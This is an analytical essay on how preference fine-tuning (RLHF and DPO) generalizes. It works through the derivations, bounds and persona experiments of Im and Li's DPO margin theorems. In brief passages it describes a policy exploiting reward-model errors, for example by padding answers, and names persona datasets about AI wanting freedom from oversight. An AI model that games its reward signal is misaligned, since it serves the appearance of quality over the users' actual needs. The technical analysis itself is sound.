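# Out-of-distribution generalization of language models after preference fine-tuning, and the case for in-distribution guarantees first

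## Preference fine-tuning, and what counts as out of distribution

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after training on written demonstrations of good answers. Developers then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, describe training on demonstrations and preferences as a standard part of model development, and name GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models that rely on it.

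Preference comparisons cover only a small fraction of what people later ask a chatbot, but tuned models handle much of the rest. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training on demonstrations already lets a model follow instructions outside the training set. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human comparisons, could follow some instructions in languages that rarely appeared in its tuning data. Yet results can be poor even close to the training data. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested openly available tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on common preference datasets. Most of the models assigned a higher probability to the response raters preferred than to the one they rejected in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. These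 models are now old and small, but Chen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the training methods, which in their analysis fail to reach high ranking accuracy even on the training pairs.

The theorems in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) cover only new examples from the training distribution. Im and Li defend this limit by arguing that this case is still unsolved and that a solid understanding of it will later help with unfamiliar inputs. Whether they are right to study it first depends on what "out of distribution" means for a tuned model, which in turn depends on what the tuning changes.

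### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Raters find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one. Someone who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is safer (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

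The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into something a training procedure can fit. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that only the gap between two rewards affects a rater's choice:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 gives y₁ a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The model also assumes a single consistent scale, which a group of raters may lack. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank responses A, B and C consistently. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer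 C to A, so no set of three scores can match all the majority preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits the rewards explicitly. In the usual pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, sample pairs of responses from it and collect raters' choices. They train a separate network, the explicit reward model, to score responses in line with those choices. Then they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its own responses score well. In this last step the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before the step, the reference model π₀, serves as an anchor. Training maximizes the average, over the policy's own responses, of

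r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The term after the minus sign penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is distribution shift. The reward model is accurate only near the responses that raters compared, so a policy far from them can get high scores from the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It works backwards from the solution of the RLHF problem. For any given reward, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

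π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels on subtraction. What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log of how much likelier the tuned model makes a response than the reference model does. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻:

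loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. The quantity inside σ is the reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each update pushes towards a larger margin, and the push weakens as the margin grows.

The smaller β is, the further a fully trained model can move from the reference model. Chen and colleagues derive the exact optimum. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺ to y⁻, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of y⁺ against y⁻ by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When nine in ten raters prefer y⁺, that factor is 81 for β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. Real training runs stop well short of these optima, which makes their success harder to measure.

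### What a positive margin means

Im and Li count a pair as learned when its reward margin is above zero. Their population risk is the share of pairs from a given distribution whose margin is zero or negative. Before the first update, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is exactly zero and the risk is 100 per cent. A tiny increase in every margin would then bring the risk to zero. Population risk therefore measures which way training has moved the odds between two responses, not where the odds ended up.

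The example below uses one prompt, with β = 0.1 and natural logarithms. The middle column shows a plausible outcome of tuning, and the last column shows a less desirable one.

| | Reference model | Tuned model | Tuned model, both responses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rejected response | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| All other responses | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Reward margin | 0 | +0.051 | +0.051 |

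In the middle column, the preferred response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × log(0.30/0.20), or about +0.0405, and the rejected response has 0.1 × log(0.36/0.40), or about −0.0105. The margin is about +0.05, so the pair counts as learned. But the model still produces the rejected response more often than the preferred one, 36% of the time compared with 30%. The rejected response was twice as likely under the reference model, so the preferred response becomes the more likely one only when the margin exceeds 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.069.

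Chen and colleagues also distinguish reward accuracy (whether the margin is positive) from ranking accuracy (whether the preferred response is the likelier one). They hold that ranking matters more in practice, because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to a reference model. That seems right, but ranking accuracy is also a rough measure, and they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. A response of several hundred words is very unlikely, however good it is. Longer responses tend to be less likely still, and the preferred response is usually the longer of the two. Correcting for length helps only a little. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair, four tuned models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly without the correction and 53 to 54 per cent with it.

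The last column of the table shows a different gap. As *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses, DPO guarantees only a relative improvement, and the preferred response may itself become less likely. If the two probabilities drop to 0.10 and 0.12, their ratio stays the same, and so do the margin and the loss. But 78 per cent of the probability then lies on responses that no rater compared for this prompt. Zeng and colleagues report an extreme case in which a reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and never produces a third. The data contain one comparison between the two. Any policy that never gives the rejected response, and gives the preferred one at least some of the time, minimizes the DPO loss, even if it puts most of its probability on the third response, which is absent from the data. The RLHF solution cannot put any probability on the third response,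 because it only reweights what the reference model already produces.

### New prompts, new responses, new preferences

An input is in distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the preference training data, and out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. A preference pair has a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which is better, so the distributions can differ in any of these.

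Most people who say "out of distribution" have new prompts in mind. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers judged both sets, which should keep the standard of a good summary roughly fixed while the material changes. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, and it can be small or large. Karouzos and colleagues treat a move from Reddit's AskEngineers forum to AskCulinary as a near shift, because the question-and-answer format stays the same and only the subject and manner of reasoning change. New prompts usually bring new kinds of responses too, since a summary of a news report reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post.

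Responses can change while the prompts stay the same. Lin and colleagues isolated this case by keeping the validation prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, generating new responses with versions of Llama 3 8B, and having GPT-4 judge them. In training, new responses most often come from the policy itself, because tuning changes the model whose responses the raters compared. Zhao gives verbosity as an example. Suppose raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out important qualifications. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained against it may then produce answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps the reader. The system has then left its training distribution even though the prompts are ordinary. Coverage is the extent to which the training responses include those the tuned policy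 may produce.

DPO has a similar problem because developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that generated the responses as the reference model where possible. When that model is unavailable, they first fit a reference model to the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

New preferences change the verdicts on which response is better. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that a preference dataset is fixed, while tastes differ by region, demographic group and language, and drift over time. For example, given a thorough answer and a short answer to a medical question, 70 of 100 annotators might prefer the thorough one, while 70% of the eventual users prefer the short one. The majority verdict flips, although the prompt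 and both responses are the same and no individual has changed their mind. *TPO* (2026) calls such a change in the mix of people a group-level shift, and distinguishes it from a change of prompts within one group.

The difference between this last case and the others matters for any guarantee. When only the prompts or the responses are new, the standard implicit in the training labels still holds, so a model that had learned it would do well. But if the preferences are new, a model that had learned the training labels perfectly would get every flipped pair wrong, and more data of the same kind would not help.

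Experiments often combine these shifts. In their broader tests, Lin and colleagues trained on one of three preference datasets and evaluated on five others, which differ in both prompts and responses. Such a test can measure a drop in accuracy but can't identify its cause. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) is an early attempt to separate the shifts. It measures reward models with the prompts shifted, with the responses shifted, and with both shifted.

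### Unseen inputs and unfamiliar ones

A prompt can be new without being out of distribution. Im and Li use a dataset of statements that fit or contradict a given personality. A model might train on the statement "I prefer to play it safe rather than taking bigger risks" and be tested on a statement about wanting stable, low-risk investments. The test statement is worded differently but comes from the same distribution, because both statements are drawn from the same collection of risk-averse remarks and placed in the same question template.

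Failure on an unseen input does not show that the distribution has shifted, either. Zhao discusses networks that learn addition modulo a prime number p, a problem whose sums form a table of p² entries. Researchers train on a random part of the table and test on the rest, so the training and test sums follow the same distribution. A network may still answer every training sum correctly and fail on the test sums for a long stretch of training, because it has memorized the training sums but not yet learned the rule. This is a failure of in-distribution generalization, and Im and Li seek in-distribution guarantees meant to rule out similar failures in preference learning.

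In this field, "out of distribution" nearly always means outside the preference data, but it is often mistaken for outside everything the model has read. The preference data are a very small part of that reading. Llama 3, according to Zeng and colleagues, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose developers tune such a model on AskEngineers and someone asks it how to rescue a curdled sauce. The preference pairs don't cover sauces, but the pretraining corpus very probably contains a great many pages on them. Tuning therefore doesn't have to teach the model to cook. It only has to carry over a leaning towards accurate and complete answers, which is much easier. Zhao cautions that a model can look robust on a benchmark merely because the benchmark resembles something in the pretraining mixture, which is usually too opaque for outsiders to check.

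A model's success on remote requests is less surprising if they are remote only from the fine-tuning set. A poor ranking close to the training data may be left over from the reference model, with a margin that is positive but too small to reverse it. But even when a model is familiar with a subject, a preference it learned on one kind of prompt, such as a preference for caution, may not carry over to another. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) left open how DPO policies generalize out of distribution compared with policies trained on an explicit reward, and the derivation of the DPO loss does not resolve the question. Answering it requires proofs with stated assumptions about the data, and experiments that change one part of the preference pair at a time.

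## A guarantee for familiar inputs: how DPO's reward margins grow

Most theories of generalization either assume that training runs until the loss is almost zero or ignore the training process. Neither approach suits preference fine-tuning, which developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, while the loss is still a sizeable fraction of its starting value. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) instead followed each pair's reward margin from the first update and worked out when it becomes positive. They published a revised version with a much stronger bound at NeurIPS 2025, titled *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* In outline, they show that if prompts form tight, well-separated groups, a short run of DPO gives a positive margin to every training pair and to nearly every new pair from the same groups.

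The running example is Anthropic's persona dataset, which includes the risk-averse statements mentioned earlier. For each persona, the dataset has 500 statements that fit and 500 that don't. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say one of these statements. The preferred response is Yes if the statement fits the persona and No if it doesn't, so every response is a single word, and much of the proof depends on this.

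### From weights to margins

The earlier layers of a language model turn a prompt x into a list of d numbers, its embedding g(x). The last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Im and Li assume that each response is one token and that training changes only W.

Let u be a vector with 1 in the position of the preferred token, −1 in the position of the rejected token and 0 everywhere else. The log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are then u · W g(x), because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total and the total cancels. Subtracting the log odds of the reference model, whose matrix is W₀, and multiplying by β gives the reward margin:

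r = β u · (W − W₀) g(x)

DPO lowers its loss by gradient descent, which takes many small steps. The proof replaces the steps with a continuous approximation, gradient flow, in which a constant τ sets the pace. With N training pairs, the weights change at the rate

τ dW/dt = (β/N) Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) uᵢ g(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each pair i pushes W towards its preferred token for embeddings that resemble its own. The factor σ(−rᵢ) gives the strength of the push. It starts at 1/2, when all margins are zero, and falls to 1/4 when the margin reaches log 3, or about 1.10.

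Putting this rate into the formula for the margin of some pair j gives

τ drⱼ/dt = (β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · (uᵢ · uⱼ) · (g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ))

So pair i affects pair j through the product of two numbers. The first, uᵢ · uⱼ, depends on which responses the two pairs share and whether those responses are preferred or rejected in each. It is 2 if both pairs prefer Yes to No, −2 if one prefers Yes to No and the other prefers No to Yes, and 0 if they have no token in common. If they share only one token, it is 1 when that token is preferred in both or rejected in both, and −1 otherwise. The second is the inner product of the embeddings, which is large when the model represents the two prompts similarly.

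Opposite examples can help each other because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose the right answer is Yes for a statement about playing it safe and No for one about enjoying large risks. The response factor is then −2. If the statements' embeddings point in opposite directions, their inner product is also negative, so learning to answer No to the second statement pushes the model towards Yes on the first.

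During training, only the factors σ(−rᵢ) change, because the data determine everything else in advance. The N equations therefore involve only the margins and some constants, so Im and Li can bound the margins without tracking the weights.

### The same equation for a prompt outside the training set

Nothing in the derivation requires pair j to be a training pair. For a new prompt x̃, with its own response vector ũ, the margin follows

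τ dr̃/dt = (β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · (uᵢ · ũ) · (g(xᵢ) · g(x̃))

For a new pair, the sum still runs over the training pairs. The only structural difference is that a new pair does not appear in its own sum. So if a new prompt lies among the training prompts and has the same responses, its margin will grow much as theirs do.

The equation also applies to prompts from outside the training distribution, as long as training changes only W. If a prompt's embedding is perpendicular to those of all the training prompts, every term in the sum is zero, so the margin stays at zero, which population risk counts as an error. The margin also stays at zero if neither of the two responses occurs in the training pairs. It can fall below zero for a prompt that closely resembles the training prompts if its users want the opposite answer to the one the labellers preferred. Then ũ changes sign, and the margin falls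 as fast as it would have risen.

Im and Li note that similarities to the training prompts may mean little for an input that the training set represents poorly.

### Clusters of prompts

How fast the margins grow depends on the inner products, and for these the proof needs a model of the data. Im and Li suppose that there are K concepts, such as risk aversion or agreeableness. Each concept has one cluster of prompts that fit it and one of prompts that contradict it. The embedding of a prompt on concept i is

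b ± cᵢ + noise

Here cᵢ is a unit vector that represents the concept, with a plus sign for prompts that fit it and a minus sign for prompts that contradict it. All embeddings share the component b, a vector of length l_b. The concept directions are perpendicular to one another and to b. The noise is Gaussian, with variance v² in each of the d dimensions. The training set contains Q prompts from each cluster, so N = 2KQ.

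Within a cluster, every prompt has the same preferred response and the same rejected one. Labellers in this model never make mistakes or disagree, though Im and Li study wrong labels in a separate paper. Two concepts can share a response token but cannot have the same pair of responses. Z is the greatest number of times any one token occurs across the concepts' responses.

If we leave out the noise, we can calculate how much each kind of training pair contributes to the growth of a given margin. The last column of the table uses l_b = 1/2.

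| Training pair i comes from | Response factor | Inner product | Product for l_b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cluster | 2 | 1 + l_b² | 2.5 |
| The opposite cluster of the same concept | −2 | l_b² − 1 | 1.5 |
| Another concept with one token in common | 1 or −1 | l_b² | 0.25 or −0.25 |
| Another concept with no token in common | 0 | l_b² | 0 |

A concept's own 2Q training pairs contribute 4Q in total, whatever the value of l_b. At the start, when σ(−rᵢ) is 1/2, this contribution makes each margin grow at about 2Qβ²/(Nτ). Since N = 2KQ, this rate equals β²/(Kτ), so doubling the number of concepts halves it. The number of prompts per cluster, Q, cancels out, so collecting more statements about each persona does not by itself make the average margin grow faster.

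### The two theorems

The training theorem requires the shared component's length, l_b, to be between 1/4 and 1/2. Z can be at most 1/(4l_b²), which is 4 for the shortest shared component and 1 for the longest. The number of dimensions d can be at most 5Q, and the noise must satisfy v ≤ 1/(32√Q).

The proof follows the margins until the first of them reaches log 3. Up to that moment every σ(−rᵢ) lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so a concept's own pairs push each margin upwards at a rate of at least Qβ²/(Nτ). Under the conditions on Z and v, noise and the pull of other concepts can cancel at most three-eighths of that, and all the margins keep rising. Im and Li then round generously. They use a quarter of Qβ²/(Nτ) as the slowest possible rate and ten times Qβ²/(Nτ) as the fastest. At the stopping time

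τ₁ = Nτ log 3 / (10Qβ²)

every training margin lies between log 3/40, or about 0.027, and log 3. Substituting N = 2KQ turns the stopping time into Kτ log 3/(5β²), so the length of training that the theorem calls for is proportional to the number of concepts.

The lower limit guarantees little about what a user would see. A margin r multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e^(r/β), so at β = 0.1 the smallest guaranteed margin changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3. In the earlier example, where the reference model made the rejected response twice as likely, the preferred one would still be less likely. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still have the low ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured. Rounding accounts for part of this weakness. If the theorem used the unrounded five-eighths from the proof, the smallest margin at τ₁ would be about 0.069, and the odds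 would almost double. The choice of β matters more. Im and Li set it to 0.01 in their experiments, and at that value a margin of 0.027 multiplies the odds by 16.

The second theorem extends the result to new prompts from the same clusters. A new prompt brings its own noise, which might by chance give it an unusual inner product with some of the training prompts. If none of these inner products strays too far, the new margin rises throughout training and is positive at τ₁. The tail of the Gaussian distribution limits how often one does stray, and adding up the possibilities gives

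population risk ≤ 2KQ² e^(−Q/45)

Success on the training pairs carries over to new pairs because a training pair gains little from its own presence in the data. Its own term adds about 2dv² to a sum of roughly 4Q, and 2dv² is below 0.01 under the theorem's conditions, so training margins and new margins grow at almost the same rate. This model cannot fit its training pairs and fail on new ones, as a network that memorizes sums in modular addition does, because the embeddings are frozen and each cluster is tight, which leaves W hardly any way to fit one prompt without fitting its neighbours.

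### The guarantee in numbers

With K = 10, the error bound depends sharply on Q, the number of prompts per cluster. At Q = 700 the bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. It drops below 1 at about Q = 728 and reaches 0.055 at Q = 875 and 0.033 at Q = 900. The bound in the 2024 version, 2KQ² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6), drops below 1 only at about 7 billion prompts per cluster.

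This bound holds only if the random draw of training prompts is not too unlucky, and the theorem comes with a limit on the probability of bad luck:

8KQ^(9/4) · exp( −min( c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256 ) )

The constant c is positive, but Im and Li do not give its value. Even with the most favourable c, this "probability" is about 180 million at Q = 875 and stays above 1 until Q passes roughly 160,000. Read literally, then, the theorem gives no guarantee at the sample sizes where its error bound first looks useful.

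Most of the problem comes from simplifying the formula for the main text. Appendix B of the paper has a sharper version, which keeps Z as a variable. With the noise at its permitted maximum, the main term is

(8Z + 4)KQ² · e^( −Q/(4(Z + 2)²) )

A second term contains c, but it is smaller than the first unless c is below about 0.001. The table compares the two versions for ten concepts, leaving out the terms with c. Entries above 1 provide no guarantee.

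| Prompts per cluster (Q) | Error bound | Failure probability, main theorem | Failure probability, Appendix B, Z = 4 | Failure probability, Appendix B, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 184 | 51 million | 3.2 million | 91 |
| 700 | 1.7 | 120 million | 1.4 million | 0.21 |
| 875 | 0.055 | 180 million | 630,000 | 0.003 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 190 million | 560,000 | 0.001 |

If each concept has response tokens of its own (Z = 1), the bound on the failure probability falls below 1 at about 640 prompts per cluster, and the 5.5 per cent bound at Q = 875 is a real guarantee for data that meet the conditions. If a token occurs four times, this takes about 3,170 prompts per cluster. The factor 2KQ² in the error bound is also loose. It counts each of the N training prompts Q times, but counting each one twice would be enough, once for a deviation in each direction. With that change, the bound for ten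 concepts would fall below 1 near Q = 440. A more careful proof along the same lines could improve these constants a good deal.

A tighter calculation would not fix the way Q enters the exponent. In Appendix B the error bound is

2KQ² · exp( −ε² / (2(2 + dv² + εv)) ), where ε = 1/(16v(Z + 2))

Here ε depends on the noise v and on Z, but not on the number of prompts. The term e^(−Q/45) appears only because Im and Li set v = 1/(32√Q), which makes the clusters tighter as the dataset grows. In real data, collecting another thousand statements about risk does not make the existing ones more alike. If v is fixed, a larger Q makes the Appendix B bound worse, through the factor Q², and eventually violates the condition on v. So the theorem does not show that error falls exponentially as developers collect more examples from the same source, even though the formula seems to imply it.

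### Whether real embeddings meet the conditions

Im and Li compared the data model with embeddings of persona statements from real language models. Embeddings from different personas have a high average cosine similarity, which is consistent with a shared component. Subtracting that component brings the average similarity close to zero, as expected if the directions for separate concepts are nearly perpendicular.

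The quantities in the theorem are much harder to match. For each persona, they scaled the embeddings of the fitting statements to an average length of 1 and measured the average squared distance from the mean as 0.227, which they describe as relatively small. In the theorem this quantity is dv², and the conditions d ≤ 5Q and v ≤ 1/(32√Q) limit it to at most 5/1024, or about 0.005, whatever the size of the dataset. The measured value is about 46 times that limit. Appendix B also allows a looser condition, v ≤ 1/(4√Q), which embeddings like these could meet, but the error bound is then over 200,000 for a single concept with 820 prompts per cluster.

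The noise also varies more in some directions than in others, whereas the model assumes equal variance in all of them. Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and equal variance across them would give the covariance matrix a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 0.004. The measured value was 0.058, which is what one would expect if most of the variation lay in around 15 directions. Statements about the same persona seem to differ in a few systematic ways, perhaps in topic or phrasing.

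With 4,096 dimensions, the condition d ≤ 5Q requires at least 820 prompts per cluster. The persona dataset has only 500, or 450 without the test statements. This violation is probably the least serious, since d enters the proof only through dv² and the term with the unknown constant c. With noise as low as the theorem requires, a few thousand extra dimensions would do little harm.

The responses also break the theorem's conditions. Every persona has the same two answers, Yes and No, but the theorem excludes concepts with identical responses and requires Z to be at most 4. This violation may have only a limited effect, because another persona's Yes and No clusters push a given margin equally in opposite directions through the shared component. If the clusters are the same size, the two effects cancel at the start of training.

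The shared component may be too large. In the data model with l_b no greater than 1/2, two embeddings from different concepts have a typical cosine similarity of at most 0.2, which few people would call high. Im and Li also give an extension that doesn't require concepts to be exactly perpendicular. It allows two concept directions to have an inner product of up to 1/384 if Z = 1, and half that if Z = 4, in exchange for a smallest training margin of log 3/80. Many individual pairs of personas could exceed that limit even if the average similarity is near zero.

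### Training on one persona, then on sixteen

Im and Li picked 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at random from the Anthropic data, trained on 90 per cent of the statements and tested on the rest. They trained only the last layer in one set of runs, as the theory assumes, and all of the model's parameters in another, so that the embeddings could change too. The full fine-tuning runs used three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base. They repeated the tests on the older Llama-2-7B.

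With more personas, training margins and test margins both grew more slowly, and the final test error was higher. These are the results for two of the models after full fine-tuning:

| Personas | Mistral: test error | Mistral: training margin | Qwen: test error | Qwen: training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.99 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
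| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

A straight line fits test error against the number of personas well. R², the share of the variation the line explains, is 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen. Each extra persona adds about 0.8 percentage points of error in Mistral and 2.6 in Qwen. The Mistral and Qwen lines are each fitted to four points, and the smallest non-zero error, 0.8 per cent of about 200 test statements, is one or two mistakes.

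This is decent evidence for the trend. Three models from different developers show it, and it holds under full fine-tuning, which the proof does not cover. The effect could well have disappeared once the embeddings were free to adapt.

The experiments do not test the bound. With 450 training statements per cluster, 2KQ² e^(−Q/45) equals 18 for one persona and 147 for eight, and an error rate cannot exceed 1, so no result could have contradicted it. An upper limit proportional to K also does not imply that the error is proportional to K. K appears in the bound because Im and Li sum the probability of a stray inner product over all the concepts, including those that share no token with the new prompt and cannot affect its margin.

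The theory makes a sharper prediction about the speed of learning, which is that early margins should grow in proportion to 1/K. With eight personas instead of one, Mistral's final training margin was 13 per cent lower and Qwen's 64 per cent lower, both far short of an eightfold reduction. The comparison is not quite fair, because the theory describes the early phase of gradient flow. The full fine-tuning runs used AdamW, which rescales each update, and Mistral's average margins had gone well past log 3, where the theorem stops applying. Slower growth at an equal number of training steps is also weak support for this theory specifically, because almost any learner that divides a fixed number of updates among more kinds of material will make less progress on each.

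The choice of personas also makes the results harder to interpret. Each set was a separate random draw, so the run with two personas does not add one to the run with one. The single persona was a belief in rule utilitarianism, while the pair consisted of agreeableness and a desire to be free of human oversight at times. The set of eight included political conservatism, support for gun rights, and two personas about an AI's willingness to give up being helpful, honest and harmless for the sake of some later aim. Those last two may well have similar embeddings. If so, some of the extra error comes from overlap between particular personas and would not have appeared with eight unrelated ones. Several random draws for each K would have helped to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number of personas.

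"Diverse human values" also has a restricted meaning here. The data cover many subjects, but everyone agrees on the one correct answer for each statement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies types of users who want different things. Full feedback from every type makes it possible to learn the best policy in the limit, but no DPO-style direct loss can do so while also using the data efficiently. More examples per cluster would not remove that obstacle, which Im and Li's model excludes by assumption.

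### Responses longer than one token

The proof covers only one-token responses, but chatbots' answers are usually longer. The softmax total cancels in the one-token case because the model computes the probabilities of Yes and No from the same embedding. In longer responses, after the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ, the model computes their next tokens from different embeddings, so the totals no longer match.

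Im and Li give a partial result. The implicit reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens, and they derive an equation for how the reward of a single token y changes. As before, every training pair i has weight σ(−rᵢ). The equation has three kinds of term, each containing an inner product between the embedding from which the model predicts y and the embedding at some position in a training response.

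- Where the training response has the same token y, a preferred response raises the reward of y and a rejected one lowers it.
- A second term compares two probabilities: how likely the model is to produce y at the training position, and how likely it is to produce the training token where y now stands.
- The last term depends on how similar the model's whole distribution over next tokens is at the two positions.

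The second and third kinds depend on the model's current probabilities, which change whenever W changes. The margins alone therefore no longer determine how the margins grow, and either positive or negative terms can dominate at different stages of training. Im and Li give no bound for this case. They expect that having different contexts' embeddings point in separate directions will help here too, because embedding similarity still multiplies every term. They also expect the scale of the model and the data to matter even more than it does for one-word answers.

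## Theory with noisy labels, shifting rewards and thin coverage

Im and Li's theorems on DPO assume that every label is correct and that the data stay the same throughout training. In practice, labellers make mistakes, and in RLHF the policy keeps producing new responses after the labellers have finished. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The resulting guarantees are mostly weaker, but some include a term that the clean-label theorems lack, which measures the distance between the training data and the prompts the model later receives or the responses it later produces.

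### Wrong labels and uncertain ones

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, add labelling errors to their earlier analysis. The theory still covers one-token responses and a short training run, but it now models one behaviour instead of many personas. It also extends to two methods related to DPO, IPO (which uses a squared loss) and SLiC (a hinge loss).

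The simpler of the two noise models flips each label with the same probability ε. In the second, labellers pick the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the difference in true reward, so they make more mistakes on close pairs. With ω = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes. The theorem for the first model also holds for the second, with small corrections.

Im and Li also change the data model by treating embeddings as points on a sphere, because the embeddings of persona statements in Llama-3.1-8B have an average length of 139.6 with a standard deviation of about 1. The N training prompts split evenly into two clusters, one for prompts that fit the behaviour and one for prompts that contradict it. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Its density at a unit vector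 x is proportional to e^(κ μ·x), where μ is the cluster's central direction and κ the concentration. The theorem uses γ = 2κ/d, where d is the dimension, because a cluster needs a larger κ to stay equally tight as d grows. The angle between the two central directions is 2φ.

A flipped label reverses the response vector u in the margin equation, so a mislabelled pair pushes the weights the wrong way. On average each pair's push shrinks by a factor of (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. Random fluctuations in the total shrink as 1/√N, and the right direction wins if the data are numerous enough for the remaining signal to exceed them. In the informal version of the theorem, with C a constant, the noise rate must satisfy

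ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

and the population risk is then at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

The risk bound does not depend on the noise rate, but it holds only when that rate is below the threshold. It also requires training to stop early, while the boundary between Yes and No is still close to the direction of the first update.

Solving the threshold for N shows that, for loose clusters and up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Raising the noise rate ε from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore requires (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times as many examples, and halving γ requires four times as many. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25 per cent of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human judgements on chatbot replies. A noise rate of 25 per cent requires four times as many examples as clean labels would.

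At ε = 1/2, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the expected risk is one half. At higher ε the model would learn the opposite preference, so the risk curve is symmetric about the point (1/2, 1/2) and nearly straight close to it.

The conditions of the formal version almost rule out its use. It requires cos φ to be below 0.2, which puts the two central directions more than 157 degrees apart. It also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N), so N must exceed e^24, or about 26 billion examples. Real embeddings are not close to this arrangement. In Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li measured a distance between the two cluster means of 18.3 for one behaviour and 5.1 for another. If those distances are on the same scale as the average length of 139.6, the angles are roughly 8 and 2 degrees. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the component that all embeddings share, which the sphere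 model does not represent separately.

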